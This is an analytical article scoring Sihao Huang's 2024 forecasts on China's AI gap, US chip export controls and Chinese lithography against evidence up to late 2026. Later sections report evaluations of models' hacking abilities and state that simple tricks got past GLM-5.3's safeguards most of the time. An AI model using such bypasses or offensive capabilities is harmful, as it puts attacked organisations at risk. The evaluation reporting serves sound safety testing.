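# Sihao Huang's 2024 forecasts on China's AI progress and US–China agreements

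## Who is Sihao Huang, and what kind of forecasts did he make?

Sihao Huang is a researcher who works on semiconductor policy and AI governance. On 18 July 2024, the 80,000 Hours Podcast, an interview series about global risks and how to work on them, released a conversation of more than two hours between him and Luisa Rodriguez, one of its hosts. She asked how good Chinese AI was, how US restrictions on chip sales were affecting it, and whether the US and China could agree on anything about AI's dangers. The most capable AI models at the time, called frontier models, came from a few Western companies. Huang estimated the capability gap, the time Chinese models take to match US models, at one and a half to two years. Much of what he said about policy depended on that gap lasting.

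Huang comes from Guangzhou, grew up partly in Singapore and later moved to New York. He studied physics and electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to his Marshall Scholarship profile, while there he also started a company that built satellite electronics and space propulsion systems. By the time of the interview, he was a technology and security policy fellow at RAND, a US research organisation that advises the government, and a doctoral candidate in politics at Oxford, where he was also affiliated with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

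Between those posts he spent the 2022–23 academic year in Beijing, researching industrial policy. ChatGPT came out that winter, and he watched Chinese officials scramble to respond. Engineers told him in mid-2023 that they could not get enough chips. Some labs were wiring together old and new Nvidia processors, Huawei chips and even gaming graphics cards, and the systems crashed every few days.

He also helped run a track two dialogue on AI between the US and China. Diplomats use "track one" for talks between governments and "track two" for talks between people outside government, such as academics and retired officials. Huang would not describe his own dialogue. On the podcast, he defended a policy of both restricting China and talking with it, and his work covered both.

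Huang had already published part of that position before July 2024. Huang and Drexel (2023) argued in *China goes on the offensive in the chip war*, a *Foreign Affairs* article, that China was making unexpected progress on advanced processors despite the restrictions. They wanted Washington to keep its "small yard, high fence" approach (strict limits on a narrow set of technologies), close the loopholes and extend the rules further up the supply chain.

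### The chips, and the rules on selling them

Compute is the processing power used to train or run an AI model. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps. Booth (2025) reported in *How China Is Advancing in AI Despite U.S. Chip Restrictions* that GPT-4 took roughly 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2 had four years earlier. US policy focused on chips mostly because they are physical goods that customs officers can stop, while training data and new algorithms cross borders easily through the internet and published papers.

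Nvidia, an American company, designs the processors behind most frontier models, and Huang put its share of the market at more than 90%. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Manufacturers name each generation of chip technology, called a process node, in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser, more efficient chips. By 2024, Chinese factories had reached seven nanometres, a node that was new elsewhere in 2018.

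A country can reach an advanced node and announce a chip made at it, but still have very few of those chips if its yield is low. Yield is the share of a wafer's chips that work, and a wafer is the silicon disc on which factories print them. If a wafer holds 60 large AI chips, a yield of 80% gives 48 usable ones and a yield of 30% gives 18, for about the same cost and machine time.

The printing step is called lithography. Manufacturers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest features, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells EUV machines. Inside each machine, lasers hit droplets of tin tens of thousands of times a second, turning them into plasma that gives off light close to x-rays. Almost perfectly flat mirrors focus this light onto the wafer. Huang said one machine cost around $150 million and the latest version over $300 million. He said a manufacturer "pretty much" needs one to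 go below five nanometres.

American export controls, the rules that restrict sales of such chips and machines to China, had built up over about six years when he spoke. The US first targeted particular companies, acting against the telecoms firm ZTE in April 2018 and against Huawei in 2019, initially over Huawei's 5G business. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes both measures as a landmark for China's national security community. Self-sufficiency in chips was already a leading industrial goal in China. The US and the Netherlands then kept EUV machines out of the country. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quoted the White House official Michael Kratsios calling the equipment restrictions of Donald Trump's first term "probably one of the strongest actions that we ever took", though he was praising the president he serves.

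The rules of 7 October 2022 went much further. One part extended the equipment ban from EUV to older lithography systems capable of seven- and five-nanometre production, and to other tools and chemicals that a chip factory needs. The other part restricted AI chips themselves. Gregory Allen, a CSIS analyst, told the House science committee in written testimony that the rules set thresholds for total processing power and interconnect speed, and that officials knew these would stop sales of Nvidia's A100 and its upcoming H100.

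Interconnect speed is the rate at which chips pass data to one another. A large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips, which must exchange results constantly, so slow links leave fast chips waiting. The idea, as Huang told it, was to let China keep enough computing for TikTok and shopping recommendations while making frontier training hard. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the two banned chips with slower links. (Huang also described the H800 at one point as an H100 with some cores disabled. What mattered under the 2022 rules was the slower interconnect.)

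This did not work as intended. Chinese engineers built efficient training clusters from the weakened chips, and Huang named DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen among the models trained on those clusters. Lennart Heim, who works on compute at RAND, told Booth that for a year China could buy chips that were "basically as good".

In October 2023 the US closed that gap by dropping the reliance on interconnect speed. The new rules limited a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which is total performance divided by the area of the silicon that does the processing (about 800 square millimetres on an H100). The density limit makes it harder to stay under the total performance limit by selling smaller chips of the same quality. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a paper critical of the controls, points out that these thresholds were low enough to catch some consumer graphics cards, including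 the RTX 4090. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, with far less processing power than the H100 but higher memory bandwidth. That made it weak for training and very good for inference, which means running finished models. Chinese companies were buying it when Huang gave his interview.

### An argument in four steps

Huang never set out his whole case in one place, but the parts fit together as a chain:

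1. Export controls limit how many advanced chips China has.
2. A shortage of chips keeps Chinese developers out of the largest training runs.
3. The resulting American lead lets the US regulate its own AI without fear that China will overtake it.
4. The US should use that freedom to talk to China about the risks.

Huang was fairly sure that the controls would limit China's chip supply in the near term, because Chinese factories were relying on a fixed stock of imported machines. He called the controls a "moving target" and said the US would have to keep updating them as China changed its strategy, so his forecast assumes that the US does this.

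The claim that scarce chips limit the largest training runs is also a prediction, and it is much more open to dispute. Chinese companies had already come close to GPT-4 with stockpiled and weakened hardware, but Huang's point was about the next generation of models. American companies were talking of clusters costing $10 billion or $100 billion, and he called it an "open question" whether China could build models of the class he expected from GPT-5 or GPT-6. He also said the reasoning holds only while models improve mainly through more compute, which "may not last forever".

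*Whack-a-Chip* disputes this step, arguing that further limits on high-end chips will not do enough to hold back China's AI because better software gets more out of the remaining hardware. Ritwik Gupta, one of its authors, gave Booth the example of Hunyuan-Large, a model from the Chinese company Tencent that beat Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model on several benchmarks. Gupta's group found that Tencent had trained it on H20s, a chip that was supposed to be poor for training. Heim answered that controls "mostly hit you on quantity" and would have more effect as training runs grew. The two positions are partly compatible. One strong model trained on permitted chips is little evidence of whether its maker could carry out a run ten times larger. But it does show that fewer or weaker chips don't necessarily lead to worse models at a given moment, and the policy depended on them doing so.

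The claim about regulation concerns American politics more than Chinese technology. Huang said the controls had already "measurably enabled us to slow down AI development" and to regulate without looking over one's shoulder, but he offered no measurement. In the same interview he remarked that the US and UK still had no comprehensive AI laws, and that an average engineer at Google DeepMind probably worries about Anthropic and OpenAI, not Baidu. If that is right, a lead over China removes one excuse for haste but does not reduce the rivalry between Western companies.

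Huang's support for talking to China is a policy view, which no event can prove true or false. He argued for it with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by cooperating, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. He imagined an autonomous weapon that sometimes kills the wrong people but reacts in a tenth of a second, where a human takes minutes. Both armies would rather not field it, but neither can risk being the only one without it. Huang proposed tying AI to other issues on which the two governments could trade concessions, developing ways to check what the other side is building, and making a credible promise that whoever reaches transformative AI first will share the benefits.

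It is doubtful that an American lead makes such talks more likely. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, told Booth there was a reluctance to include China in talks at all, on the reasoning that a country that is ahead has no reason to share anything. The controls don't make Beijing friendlier either. Huang said Chinese diplomats at the United Nations complained about a country building "small clubs" around new technology, which he took to mean the US and its chip rules.

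His case for dialogue does not depend on the lead. He told 80,000 Hours that China could pose a catastrophic risk even while behind in AI, by running models that Western companies release for free, stealing others, or training small specialised systems for biology or hacking that need little compute. Someone could reject everything he said about chips and still support the same talks for this reason.

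### Four kinds of claim

Sentences that sound alike in conversation need different tests. Huang moved freely between describing the present, predicting, imagining and advising, often within one answer.

| Kind of claim | Example from the interview | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of 2024 | Four or five Chinese developers were contenders for GPT-4-level systems | Evidence about mid-2024, whatever happened later |
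| Forecast | China cannot make its own advanced lithography machines for at least the next few years | Events since July 2024 |
| Conditional scenario | If American AI investment slumps while Chinese firms find profitable uses for AI, China could pull ahead | Testable only if the slump comes |
| Recommendation | China should set up a body to coordinate AI safety | Whether anyone did it, which is a separate matter from whether it was good advice |

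The forecasts are harder to score than they look in the table. Rodriguez asked Huang how likely China was to bring its chip supply chain home, and later asked for the odds that Chinese safety rules would become real. Huang gave no number either time. He preferred phrases such as "quite plausible" and "I would bet on", so readers can't calculate his accuracy and can only check whether events went the way he leaned.

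His dates are loose as well. On chips he referred to "the next few years", then a much less certain period "three, five years or more" away, and then "2030 or beyond". By December 2026 a little under two and a half years had passed, which is long enough to test his near-term forecasts. It is too early to judge the rest wrong, although a Chinese breakthrough sooner than he forecast would already count as evidence.

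Some of the boldest wording in the transcript is Rodriguez's. She summarized Huang's view as saying that within five years China "very plausibly" could develop different technologies to achieve similar aims. He replied that this sounded about right and added that predicting technology is really hard. Huang himself said that China "could potentially" find other routes, and it is fairer to judge him by that wording. He also said he was "hopeful" that safety ideas would spread into Chinese regulation, which is a stronger claim than that they should spread but weaker than a prediction that they would.

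Huang gives no date of his own for the arrival of advanced AI. His line "Let's say it's the year 2040" could be mistaken for a forecast, partly because the producers put it at the start of the episode, but it introduces a hypothetical. He describes AI systems that are close to human ability in almost every domain and can do AI research themselves. He then asks who should decide whether to let such systems speed up their own development, and how to keep a frightened nuclear power from attacking the country about to do it. Elsewhere he mentions transformative AI in 50 or 80 years as a slow case that would still leave too little time to prepare, and he reports that the head of a Beijing laboratory thinks general intelligence is plausible within a decade or so.

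## Did Chinese AI models stay as far behind as he expected?

They did not. By most measurements, Chinese models were four to eight months behind American ones in 2026, less than half the lag Huang estimated in 2024. American companies still made the most capable models, as he had expected.

On 80,000 Hours, Huang estimated that China was "about 1.5 years or two years behind" in language models, because GPT-4 was trained in the middle or end of 2022, by his dating, and Chinese models were getting close to it in mid-2024. In computer vision, he thought China was already at the frontier. He also thought Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were as good as Western ones, though closed American models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were still ahead. When Rodriguez asked whether China was catching up, holding steady or falling behind, he answered that it was "not closing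 in on the US and UK very fast". She later asked whether better algorithms could make up for missing chips. He thought that was possible but would still bet on US and UK developers "much more than Chinese developers".

### Counting the gap in mid-2024

Huang measured China's lag from when OpenAI trained GPT-4 to when comparable Chinese models came out. Developers usually spend months testing a model between training and release, so his method includes that time in the lag. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 16 months before the podcast.

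Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, measures the gap with an index that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one score. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model so far and calculates how long ago the leading US model was at that level, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It reached 14 months because no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024. Huang spoke just after the gap was widest, and even his lower figure is four months above Epoch's maximum.

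The individual scores from that summer fit his description well. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2-72B, released in June 2024, scored 125.3. The original GPT-4 scored 125.8, GPT-4o 128.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.0, while Meta's open-weight Llama 3-70B scored 119.3. But the margins of error are wide. Epoch's interval for Qwen2-72B runs from 116.8 to 127.4, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored four points below the March version. Because the differences between models are so small, any estimate of the lag in months is rough, and it would be harsh to mark Huang wrong about mid-2024 for being a few months off. His remark that China was not closing in very fast held up much less well.

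### DeepSeek and the compute bottleneck

On 20 January 2025, six months after the interview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, the previous September. R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch's index, above o1-preview (135.3) and below the full o1 (142.3), which came out in December. R1 came out four months after o1-preview, which matches the smallest gap in Epoch's series.

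DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general model it had released in December 2024. According to DeepSeek's technical report, training V3 took about 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 of Nvidia's slowed-down H800s, or roughly $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. That figure covers one successful run and leaves out salaries and, as DeepSeek pointed out, earlier research and test runs. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1 at $294,000, using 512 H800s, but this covers only the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

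The compute figures are easier to check than the costs. A common approximation for training compute is six times the number of parameters active for each token (a word or piece of a word), times the number of training tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch's figures are 3.4 × 10²⁴ for V3 and 4.0 × 10²⁴ for R1, compared with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. So R1 was clearly better than GPT-4 on about a fifth of the compute.

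One comparison suggests that a shortage of compute does not hold China back. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then the largest model in its GPT series. Epoch estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 100 times V3's compute. GPT-4.5 scored 137.2 and V3, counting its March 2025 update, scored 136.5. If a hundredfold advantage in compute adds less than one point, restricting chips looks like a poor way to hold a rival back.

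In Huang's defense, he already knew that DeepSeek was training on H800s, and his doubts concerned the next generation of models. Followers also need less compute than the pioneer did to reach a given level, because developers find more efficient methods over time and publish many of them. American companies can apply the same methods to far more chips. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro was seven points above o3.

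Compute also affects which ideas a company tries. Huang described a start-up from Tsinghua University whose founders had published an idea very similar to the one behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator, shortly before Sora appeared. They had worked on images first because images needed less computing power. Counting the FLOP in finished models does not measure this effect.

DeepSeek's results therefore don't refute Huang's claim about the next generation, but they weaken the case for the policy he based on it. That policy needed a lasting lead, and a lead of a few months gives a legislature very little time to act.

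### Eight months behind, or nearly level?

By 2026 the size of the gap depended heavily on what people tested, as it had the year before in evaluations by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, the best US model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI (2025) then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The model beat GPT-5 on one mathematics competition, by 93.1% to 91.8%, but solved 40% of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

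DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI (2026) placed it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI adapted item response theory, a method from school testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). CAISI fitted these numbers to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and found that V4 Pro's ability matched that of GPT-5, an American model released in August 2025.

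On CAISI's scale V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times V4's. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. The difference was very uneven across benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Type of task | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 100% |
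| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles, not public | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language, not public | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. Huang had warned in 2024 that companies can tune a model for particular benchmarks and report only the flattering ones. CAISI guarded against this by choosing its tests in advance and including two that developers could not have trained on. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly.

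The eight-month estimate is still open to criticism. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields, but it tested V4 on only one benchmark each for hacking and abstract reasoning. V4 did badly on both, and together they made up 40% of the result, while three mathematics benchmarks on which it almost tied made up 20%. CAISI estimated the hacking score from a subset of tasks, and outsiders cannot inspect PortBench. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, had responded to the 2025 evaluation with the words "American AI dominates". A different and equally reasonable weighting would give a smaller estimate, though V4 would still be behind on long, practical tasks.

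Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reports a very different result, with the two countries close to parity. Its comparison relies on Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a gap of around 3% in October. If that is a difference in Arena ratings, which are roughly 1,500 for leading models, it equals about 45 points. A model 45 points ahead wins about 56% of votes, a difference most users would barely notice. But people voting on short exchanges have little chance to see whether a model can finish hours of programming, where CAISI found the large differences.

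Some of the disagreement comes only from measuring the gap in months. Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index, half of CAISI's figure. But the average gap in ability was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which is also roughly what CAISI found between V4 and the leading American models.

### Kimi K3 and the months after it

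Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it by far the largest open-weight model yet and almost twice the size of V4, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. It also beat both in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described the American lead as "all but erased". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" that K3 had overturned the accepted estimate that China was six to eight months behind, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces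 AI gap with U.S*.

A week after the announcement, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), published a joint test of K3's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The first task was to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (also reported in Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). K3 never reached the most serious stage, running any code the attacker chooses on the target, which the US models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

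The second task was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5, although K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary. The network had no active defenders, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would have got less help from them.

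Both the enthusiasm and the deflation rested on narrow evidence, because a model like K3 could be nearly level in front-end coding and still be far behind in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, gives a better idea of the trend. It found that V4 and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag had mostly been six to ten months. AISI warned, however, that its figures did not show whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two American models made in April 2026.

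Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, soon came close. Researchers at the American company Anthropic tested it in September, five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has its own reasons to stress the danger of freely available models, but other testers also ranked GLM-5.3 highly. The security firm Irregular found that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model, though still behind the leaders (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Barry puts the lag for open models at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on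 cyber*.

### Did China reach GPT-5 level?

In April 2026, V4 matched GPT-5 in ability on CAISI's test, the major comparison least favorable to V4. This answered a question that Huang had called open less than two years earlier, in 2024.

The answer is less clear for training compute, partly because GPT-5 was not the giant training run Huang had in mind. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only about three times GPT-4's total, and labels that figure speculative. Other companies did carry out giant runs, such as xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch estimates took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a trillion-parameter model from September 2025, took an estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than GPT-4. Moonshot must have used much more for K3 if it trained all those parameters in the usual way, but a model's total size doesn't determine its training compute, as V3 shows. So there is good evidence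 that China reached GPT-5's ability, but weaker evidence that it carried out a training run of the size Huang was doubtful about. It is still unclear whether China can reach GPT-6 level.

Huang also twice described how China might take the lead. GPT-5 would disappoint and American investment would fall, but Chinese companies would keep going because their AI services were profitable. They would use the profits to research other methods, one of which would succeed. He called this path "a narrow one" and said he would not bet on it. These conditions have not occurred. GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4 on Epoch's index, and DW, the German broadcaster, puts American spending on frontier AI in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models.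 China closed most of the gap in a way Huang had given less attention, by building large language models much like the American ones, a few months later and more cheaply.

### Frontier abilities without frontier compute

Huang also argued that China could have dangerous AI without training a frontier model, by using open American models, stolen ones or small specialised systems.

His forecast about open American models proved right within a week. On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, which scored 127.8 on Epoch's index, slightly above the original GPT-4. Chinese open models then moved ahead. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 132.7 when it came out in April 2025, but V3 and R1 had both already scored higher. By November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee had concluded that the US had no open-weight model to compete with the Chinese ones at the price and performance customers wanted.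 Its investigators took evidence on how American companies were adopting Chinese models from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

Huang briefly mentioned that China might itself release dangerous systems for anyone to use, and this now looks like the more important part of his warning. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The House committee, citing public reports, described break-ins at several large South Korean banks in which the attacker used a tool running on a DeepSeek model. These are large general models, so the small specialised systems Huang described have mattered less, at least for hacking. Moonshot took a different approach from Zhipu and deliberately weakened the hacking skills of its October model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking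 ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Hacking tests will therefore be a worse guide to Moonshot's general progress from now on.

The main accusation of theft concerns distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Huang did not list it. The House committee wrote that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, and that much of China's "apparent progress" depended on this. The committee was arguing for tougher measures against China, and it is hard to say how much of V4's or K3's ability came from copying. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested distillation as a possible reason for K3's weak hacking results. That would make sense if the safeguards on public American models had left few examples of attack code to copy.

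Distillation fits Huang's general point, since it lets a company with fewer chips pick up abilities that another company paid to develop. It also supports his bet that American developers would stay ahead, because a company that depends on copying needs a more advanced model to copy. American companies can also try to block distillation. In late November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) listed export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the reasons Chinese models might slip to as much as nine months behind.

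## Did export controls limit China's chip supply as he expected?

China's own factories stayed about as limited as Huang expected. SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, was still making seven-nanometre chips in 2026 and could not make enough of them. But the limit he predicted applied only to chips made in China, and by one estimate almost half of China's AI compute in late 2026 came from foreign chips that Chinese companies had smuggled in or used remotely.

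Huang was most confident about the near term. He told 80,000 Hours that the next few years looked "quite bleak" for Chinese chipmakers because they depended on machines they had already imported. He estimated that China produced a tenth to a hundredth as many advanced wafers as the rest of the world. He thought the best Chinese AI chips were closer to Nvidia's A100 than to its successor, the H100. He found a move to five nanometres "quite plausible" but asked what the yield would be.

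He was much less certain about what would happen three to five years out. He thought China might find a way to make three-nanometre chips without EUV, or a kind of chip that doesn't depend on ever finer printing. He thought it could "probably" master EUV or a substitute by 2030 or later, at a very high cost. He estimated that developing EUV had cost the West $10 billion to $20 billion. China would also have to build up the industries that supply EUV manufacturing, including the makers of the machines that polish the mirrors.

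### Why yield matters so much

A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. An H100 is roughly 800 square millimetres, so 88 would fit by area alone, but rectangles waste space at a round edge. A common approximation for this loss, πd/√(2S), where d is the wafer's diameter and S the chip's area, subtracts 24 chips and leaves about 64. The gaps between chips reduce the number to around 60. A manufacturer that raises its yield from 20% to 60% therefore goes from 12 working chips per wafer to 36 without buying more machines.

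Yield also falls steeply as chips get bigger. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random and the share of chips with no defect is e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the yield is 82% for a phone chip of one square centimetre and 20% for an AI chip of eight. Designers can rescue some faulty chips by switching off the damaged cores. Even so, a factory with good yields on phone chips may have very low yields on large AI chips.

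### SMIC and Huawei in 2026

The best evidence on SMIC's latest process is a teardown of Huawei's flagship phone processor, described by Lee (2026) in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*. SMIC had packed the transistors more densely than before, but the process was still in the seven-nanometre class and far less efficient than those of foreign competitors. TSMC now makes two-nanometre chips. SMIC has not yet shifted to five nanometres, though Huang gave no date for that shift.

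Outsiders cannot directly check what he said about wafer output because SMIC does not publish its yields or how many seven-nanometre wafers it makes. Indirect evidence points to a shortage. Liang and Li (2026) argued in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that manufacturing capacity constrained China's AI chips more immediately than design did. James (2026) reported in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and that the company raised its prices.

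SMIC's sales are a poor guide to its output of AI processors. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, according to Ma's *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. But the AI-related products SMIC singled out for fast growth were power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which are used alongside the main processor and are mostly easier to make.

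Most public information about Huawei's Ascend processors, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, consists of company plans. Huawei expects its Ascend 960DT to be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and plans a new generation every year until 2029, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026). When Huawei first announced the 960 in September 2025, it promised about two quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, roughly what the H100 has offered since 2022. If Huawei delivers, Huang's comparison with the A100 will be out of date, as he expected it would eventually be. The plans don't show how many chips Huawei can get, which was Huang's main concern.

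AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. This memory is scarce everywhere, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), and the US restricted its sale to China in December 2024. The Chinese company CXMT announced two new memory chips in September 2026, but both were a low-power type used mainly in phones and laptops. China could therefore raise its yield of processors and still be short of finished AI chips.

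### Building the machines

Huang expected China's stock of imported lithography machines to set the limit on its chip supply. These are mostly deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet (EUV). The best of them, called immersion machines, focus light through water. A factory can use them to make seven-nanometre chips by printing a single chip layer in several passes, but each extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error.

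China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). In June 2026 it could still buy one immersion model, subject to Dutch controls, though the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would block those purchases. China's stock of DUV machines was therefore less fixed than Huang suggested.

He also said that China could not make such machines "for at least the next few years". Two years later, China began producing its own immersion machines, as Li reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (2026). Taken literally, his forecast was probably too pessimistic about China, but Chinese production is very small. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, put it at five machines a year, against ASML's 130. At five a year,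 China would need 36 years to make as many machines as it imported in four. Low and colleagues' starting estimate was that Chinese immersion machines would be in large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s.

EUV is further off. China has a prototype, but James noted that it had not made any chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but that people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source. Li (2026) reported in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the light source still had major problems with power and stability and was three to five years from mass production.

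A prototype EUV machine that can produce a working chip can still be years from commercial use. ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, but commercial production with its machines began only in 2019. An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* put China at an earlier stage than ASML had reached in 2006. At ASML's pace, China would begin commercial production around 2040. Low and colleagues anchored their estimate to the late 2030s.

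Both dates are based on a single company's history, and China has some advantages that ASML lacked, since it knows which approach works and has heavy state support. But ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, many of which China would have to replace. Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis predicted "pre-commercial" Chinese EUV machines by 2030, a stage that lasted 13 years at ASML. Huang's "2030 or beyond" is consistent with all these possibilities, so it is hard to fault but not very informative. Production on a useful scale around 2030 now looks unlikely.

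### Chips from outside the cap

Huang said there was a "pretty hard cap" on the clusters China could build with domestic chips alone. Chinese companies found several ways around it. Even some of Huawei's Ascend processors were partly made abroad. In October 2024, TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese chip designer Sophgo after a chip TSMC had made turned up in an Ascend processor. The number of Ascends therefore overstates what Chinese factories could make at the time.

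Smuggling grew much larger than Huang had described. In 2024 he guessed that tens of thousands of banned A100s and H100s had reached China, worth close to a billion dollars, and warned that the error bars were "pretty big". SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2026 that restricted Nvidia chips totaling more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up there, not counting the weaker chips Nvidia designed for China (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*). Tom's Hardware put this at as many as 1.5 million chips in *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, which assumes one kilowatt per chip. At two kilowatts, to allow for newer chips and cooling, the total would still be 750,000.

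That doesn't prove Huang's guess wrong, because more than two years of smuggling came after it. SemiAnalysis also bases the total on its own data, which it sells to clients. Some of its evidence is public, though. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (*No Red Flags*, 2026) point out that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Part of the gap has a harmless explanation. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records their next stop, so a Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia appears as trade between the two only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is consistent with AI servers.

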